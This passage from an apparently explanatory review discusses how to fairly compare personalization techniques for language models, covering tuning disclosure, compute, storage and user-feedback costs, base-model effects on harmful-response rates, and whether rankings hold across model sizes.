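- **Search space:** which settings the researchers varied, over what ranges, and how they drew the values. For example, learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 and λ from 0.01 to 100, both drawn at random on a logarithmic scale.
- **Number of trials:** how many settings they tried and how many seeds they ran for each, including failed runs and trials during development.
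- **Selection rule:** how they picked the winner. "Highest fit among runs with a safety of at least 90" is a rule that others can apply, while "best trade-off" is not.
- **Selection data:** which users, choices and safety prompts they used to pick it, and whether any of these were also in the final test.

Publishing the fit and safety scores of every run would also let readers draw the expected-best curve themselves or apply a different safety floor.

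Dodge and colleagues checked how 50 language-processing papers from a 2018 conference reported their tuning. Although 74% gave at least some of the best settings, only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Kim and colleagues also left out details about their tuned baseline. They report which values they varied, but not how many combinations they tried or how they selected the best one, so another researcher can't tell how much searching it takes to get from 16% to 5%.

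## When compute, data or the base model differ

A comparison between two techniques can be unfair even when both have the same tuning budget. One may need twice the GPU time per training run, thousands of extra safety examples or dozens of answers from the user. It may also start from a safer base model.

### Three kinds of compute cost

The cost of running a personalized system has three parts:

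total cost = one-time cost + users × cost per user + responses × cost per response

One-time compute covers the parts and settings that all users share. Per-user compute covers training and testing an adapter for each person. Per-response compute covers generating the text, including any extra drafts or memories in the prompt. A technique can use little compute in one of these categories and a lot in another, so training time alone is a poor basis for comparison.

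Best-of-N needs no training, but the compute it uses per response grows in proportion to N. At 2 GPU-seconds per draft, the almost 10,000 drafts that Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed to approach the limit at high KL would take more than five GPU-hours per answer, not counting the reward model. Best-of-16 takes 32 GPU-seconds, 30 more than a single draft. An adapter that takes 10 GPU-minutes to train and doesn't slow down generation therefore uses less total compute than best-of-16 once a user asks more than 20 questions.

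Most techniques that protect safety during training require more compute per user. Entesari and Fazlyab timed several of them in 2,000-step runs on a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. The last column uses their step times to estimate the total for 10,000 users with one such run each.

| Technique | Time per step | GPU memory | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 137 ms | 14.5 GB | 760 GPU-hours |
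| Lisa (alternates task and safety training) | 139 ms | 14.8 GB | 770 GPU-hours |
| Chance-constrained | 282 ms | 16.7 GB | 1,570 GPU-hours |
| SafeGrad | 335 ms | 26.1 GB | 1,860 GPU-hours |
| AsFT | 526 ms | 16.1 GB | 2,920 GPU-hours |

A developer could try almost four settings of ordinary fine-tuning in the time one AsFT run takes. Giving each technique the same number of trials therefore gives AsFT far more GPU time. A developer with a fixed GPU budget needs a comparison at equal GPU time, in which the faster technique gets more trials.

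Entesari and Fazlyab also tested a faster version of their method, which runs about as fast as training with an ordinary penalty. On math, its harmful-response rate was 38.0%, compared with 30.3% for the slower version. On film reviews, the two versions' rates were level. The slower version's rate on math varied by about 5 points between seeds in the main experiments, so it is unclear how much the extra training time improves safety.

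### Tuning for each user

Searching for a separate setting for each user multiplies the compute by the number of users. With 20 trials per user at 10 GPU-minutes each, a search for 10,000 users takes about 33,000 GPU-hours.

A developer could instead look for one setting that suits everybody. Running the 20 trials on a separate group of 100 users takes about 330 GPU-hours, and training each of the 10,000 users' adapters once at the chosen setting takes another 1,670. The total is about 2,000 GPU-hours, or 6% of the compute needed to tune for each user. A paper could accurately report "20 trials" in both cases, so it should also state whether the search was per user or shared.

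A setting shared by all users will leave some users' adapters with too little safety. The developer can correct this without retraining by scaling those adapters down, but has to test every adapter to find them. Running 1,000 harmful prompts at 2 GPU-seconds each takes 33 GPU-minutes, more than three times as long as training the adapter. Processing prompts in batches would reduce this, but the total compute per user should still include safety testing.

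### Storage

The provider also has to store every private adapter and load it when its user sends a request. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, tested how much of an adapter is specific to its user. They took 32 directions from one group of users' adapters and found that 54% to 68% of other users' weight changes lay along them, depending on the task, compared with under 1% for random directions.

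Their method, LINEUP, therefore trains one set of 32 small weight updates that all users share. The system uses a user's history to select candidate updates, then combines four of them in a way that depends partly on the current question. Finally, it corrects the model's internal activations using eight numbers fitted to that user.

LINEUP stores a 16-byte code for each user, while each private adapter in the comparison has 4.19 million parameters, or about 8.4 MB. For 1,024 users, including all shared parts, LINEUP needs 151 MB and private adapters need 8.6 GB. LINEUP takes less space once there are 17 or more users. For a million users, the same figures imply about 167 MB for LINEUP and 8.4 TB for private adapters.

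LINEUP also fit users better than private adapters on all six tasks. In tagging films, for instance, its accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 61.9% for private adapters. The shared bank without the eight-number code reached 63.4%, so a developer could skip per-user training and lose about one percentage point, although the system would still need each user's history.

Sui and colleagues measured fit but not safety, so LINEUP's place on a frontier between the two is unknown. Its codes are small but could still reduce safety substantially, because even a single steering vector can make a model much more likely to answer harmful requests.

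### Extra safety data

Chance-constrained fine-tuning uses 5,000 pairs of prompts and safe responses throughout training. Safe LoRA, which projects the weight changes afterwards, needs no safety examples. Entesari and Fazlyab compared the two on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been trained on the same 5,000 pairs. On film reviews, the methods were nearly equal in safety and accuracy. On math, they were equally safe, but chance-constrained fine-tuning reached 26.7% accuracy, compared with 13.5% for Safe LoRA. The extra data and time may be worthwhile only when the model has a lot to learn.

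When one technique uses safety examples, the most informative baseline is ordinary fine-tuning with the same examples mixed in. If this baseline does equally well, the benefit comes from the data.

The amount of training on those examples matters too. The Antibody method starts with its own safety training, which makes 20 passes through the examples instead of the usual 3. On the same Qwen model, the harmful-response rate before fine-tuning was 20.4% after this training and 35.0% after the usual training. Entesari and Fazlyab point out that Antibody changes both the training objective and the number of passes, so either could explain the improvement. Running the usual training for 20 passes would separate the two effects.

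### Feedback from the user

Some techniques fit a user better because they ask the user more questions. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) introduces UserAlign, which generates a pool of responses and asks the user to choose between two at a time. Each comparison sets the current favorite against the response that could still beat it by the largest margin. The method stops when no response could beat the favorite by more than a set amount. Varying that amount produces a curve of fit against the number of comparisons.

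In one test, a model generated 40 images for each request and GPT-4o-mini simulated the users. Fit was how often the simulated user preferred the selected image to the model's default. It rose from 40.7% with no comparisons to 94.7% with an average of 49 comparisons.

A system that asked about random pairs reached 84.0% with 50 comparisons. Feedback itself therefore accounts for about 43 points of UserAlign's 54-point gain, and its choice of questions for the other 11. Choosing questions carefully didn't help with very little feedback, since random pairs reached 65.3% with 5 comparisons and UserAlign needed almost 8. Most of the difference between UserAlign after 49 comparisons and a technique that asked nothing would come from the feedback.

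The results with real people are similar. When participants judged images by their own taste, the win rate after 20 comparisons was 82.4% with UserAlign and 79.2% with random pairs. This gap is smaller than the standard error of either figure. An image picked at random won 42.3% of the time.

A knockout would also be a useful baseline. If the user's preferences are consistent, comparing the current winner with each remaining image in turn finds the favorite of 40 in 39 comparisons, fewer than UserAlign's 49. UserAlign's advantage is clearer with larger pools. In a test with 1,000 text responses, it reached 96.7% after 20 comparisons, while random pairs reached 82.7%.

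UserAlign requires a new set of comparisons from the user for every request. An adapter trained on 50 choices can use them for every later request. After 100 requests, its user has made an average of half a choice per request, compared with 49 for a UserAlign user in the image test. Pădurean and colleagues did not measure safety.

### Equal costs or a third axis

If a paper claims that its method works better because of a new idea, it should give that method and the rival method the same resources. Otherwise the result may only reflect the extra safety examples, comparisons or GPU time. If the rival can't use one of these resources, the paper should at least test the rival's best version without it and report the difference in resources.

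Some costs are part of the technique and can't be equalized this way. Best-of-16 has to generate 16 drafts, and giving a fine-tuned model the same GPU time per response would change the technique. Cost can then be a third axis, as in this invented example:

| Technique | Fit | Safety | GPU-seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 2 |
| B | 72 | 92 | 32 |
| C | 69 | 90 | 4 |

B dominates A and C on fit and safety alone. When cost is included, B no longer dominates A, so A remains an option for developers who can't afford B. A still dominates C.

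Setting limits on training time, storage and user effort, then drawing an ordinary frontier for the techniques within those limits, is usually clearer than giving each its own axis. With so many axes, hardly any technique would dominate another. With a limit of 5 GPU-seconds per response, only A is on the frontier, and with a limit of 40, only B is. Two or three limits, chosen in advance, can serve developers with different budgets. User effort needs its own limit because cheaper GPUs don't make people more willing to answer questions.

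### How the starting point distorts the scores

Differences between base models can distort a comparison more than differences in compute or data. Entesari and Fazlyab used ordinary fine-tuning to train three models on a mix of half film reviews and half harmful examples. The middle columns show the harmful-response rate.

| Model | Before | After | Rise in points | Share of safe responses lost |
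|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion | 35.0% | 54.6% | 19.6 | 30% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 54.6% | 67.0% | 12.4 | 27% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 78.6% | 91.0% | 12.4 | 58% |

The smaller Qwen model is the safest after fine-tuning, although its rate of unsafe responses rose the most. Llama's rate rose as much as the larger Qwen model's, but only because Llama gave so few safe responses before fine-tuning. It lost more than half of them.

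Relative changes can mislead in the opposite direction, so readers need the rates before and after. In the memory experiments by Guo and colleagues, the LDAgent memory system raised GPT-4o-mini's harmful-response rate by 21%, from 23.1% to 28.1%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by 244%, from 9.0% to 30.9%. The two models ended up almost equally unsafe, but DeepSeek's increase was larger because it started from a much lower rate.

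The measured change in safety also depends on which checkpoint is used as the baseline. Entesari and Fazlyab first gave each model a round of safety training and measured changes from there. That round made the smaller Qwen model safer, but it raised Llama's harmful-response rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. After chance-constrained fine-tuning on film reviews, Llama's rate was 77.6%, one point below the safety-trained checkpoint but about 22 points above the original model.

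The measured gain in fit also depends on which model is the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy on the reviews from 83.0% at the checkpoint to 99.5%, but the original model had already scored 99.5%.

When two techniques start from different checkpoints, neither the final score nor the change in score isolates the technique's effect. In the math results for the smaller Qwen model, Antibody's harmful-response rate rose from 20.4% to 51.9%, while ordinary fine-tuning's rose from 35.0% to 63.7%. Antibody's final rate was lower, but its increase was slightly larger (31.5 points versus 28.7). Running both kinds of fine-tuning from both checkpoints would separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from the effect of the fine-tuning.

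Entesari and Fazlyab ran their own method, chance-constrained fine-tuning, from both the standard checkpoint and Antibody's safer one. On math, the rate was 36.0% from the standard checkpoint and 34.7% from Antibody's, so Antibody's initial advantage of almost 15 points shrank to 1.3. With Llama, Antibody's checkpoint kept most of its advantage (54.3% against 79.4%).

### A frontier across models ranks products

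*LUNAR* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) plots personalization against privacy for 19 models. Its benchmark has 150 simulated users, each with 12 weeks of synthetic app records on topics such as food, housing and travel. The models answered 300 questions with the user's complete record, about 950 entries on average, in the prompt. GPT-5.1 rated the responses from 1 to 5. A response lost privacy points if, for instance, it quoted exact times and places or drew conclusions about the user's personality.

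More personalized models tended to score lower on privacy. Four models formed the frontier: Kimi-K2.6, Gemini Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini.

Privacy differs from retained safety, because a response can reveal nothing private about the user and still contain dangerous instructions. LUNAR also didn't measure how personalization changed each model's privacy score.

Every model received the same user information in the same way, so the frontier can help a developer choose a model but not decide how to personalize it. A technique can also look good only because of the model it was tested on. Gemini Flash scored 3.90 for personalization with the complete record and 2.90 with a compressed memory, its weakest option. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.76 with the complete record, its best realistic option. Comparing Gemini Flash with compressed memory to GPT-4o-mini with the complete record would make compression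 look better, although it was worse on both models.

To compare techniques, a researcher would keep the model fixed and measure both personalization and privacy with the complete record, with retrieved entries and with a compressed memory. Zhang and colleagues measured personalization in all three settings but privacy only with the complete record.

### Do rankings hold on larger models?

The researcher should then repeat the whole comparison on several base models. A rank correlation measures how closely the order of the techniques on one model matches the order on another. It is 1 if the orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

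Correlations between method rankings on different base models should be calculated separately for fit and safety. In Entesari and Fazlyab's math experiments, the safety rankings of nine techniques were similar across three models, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.85. Rankings by how much the models learned were less consistent, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.73. For example, ordinary fine-tuning reached 63% accuracy on the smaller Qwen model, compared with 43% for a method called Booster, but on the larger Qwen model it reached only 30%, compared with Booster's 60%. Some of this variation is noise, because each figure averages only three runs.

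Many studies use models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their rankings may not hold for the much larger models behind commercial assistants. Rankings can change even within that range. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), which measures accuracy but not safety, finds that SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimization, is the worst method at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. A further test indicates that the reversal comes from model size and not from the use of LoRA. Changing the model size shifted accuracy by about 50 points, while changing the loss function shifted it by about 1, so even a small mismatch in size could hide a real difference between techniques.

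The results of Guo and colleagues can be used to check safety in larger models. The table ranks their five memory systems on each model from safest (1) to least safe (5).

| System | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| LDAgent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| MemOS | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| MemU | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| A-Mem | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

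Results on the two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, correlate closely (0.9), and those on the three large models correlate fairly well (0.5 to 0.8). Between small and large models, the correlation is only −0.3 to 0.4. A-Mem is the least safe system on both small models but among the safer ones on the large models. Testing only on small models would have identified Mem0 as a good choice but wrongly ruled out A-Mem. The pattern is only suggestive, because there are just five systems and their rates on GPT-4o-mini are all within three points of each other.

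LUNAR provides similar evidence on fit. Retrieving individual records beat Mem0's compressed memory on all 19 models, from 0.6 billion parameters to about a trillion, so model size did not change that ranking. But the complete record beat retrieval on 16 models and lost on the three smallest Qwen3 models (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters), though the margins at 8 and 14 billion were small. A researcher who tested only those three models would have recommended retrieval, which is the weaker option on most larger models.

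This evidence on large models comes from techniques that put user information into the prompt. It is still unclear whether rankings of per-user training techniques also change with model size, so a comparison on small models should include at least one model close to the size the developer intends to use.
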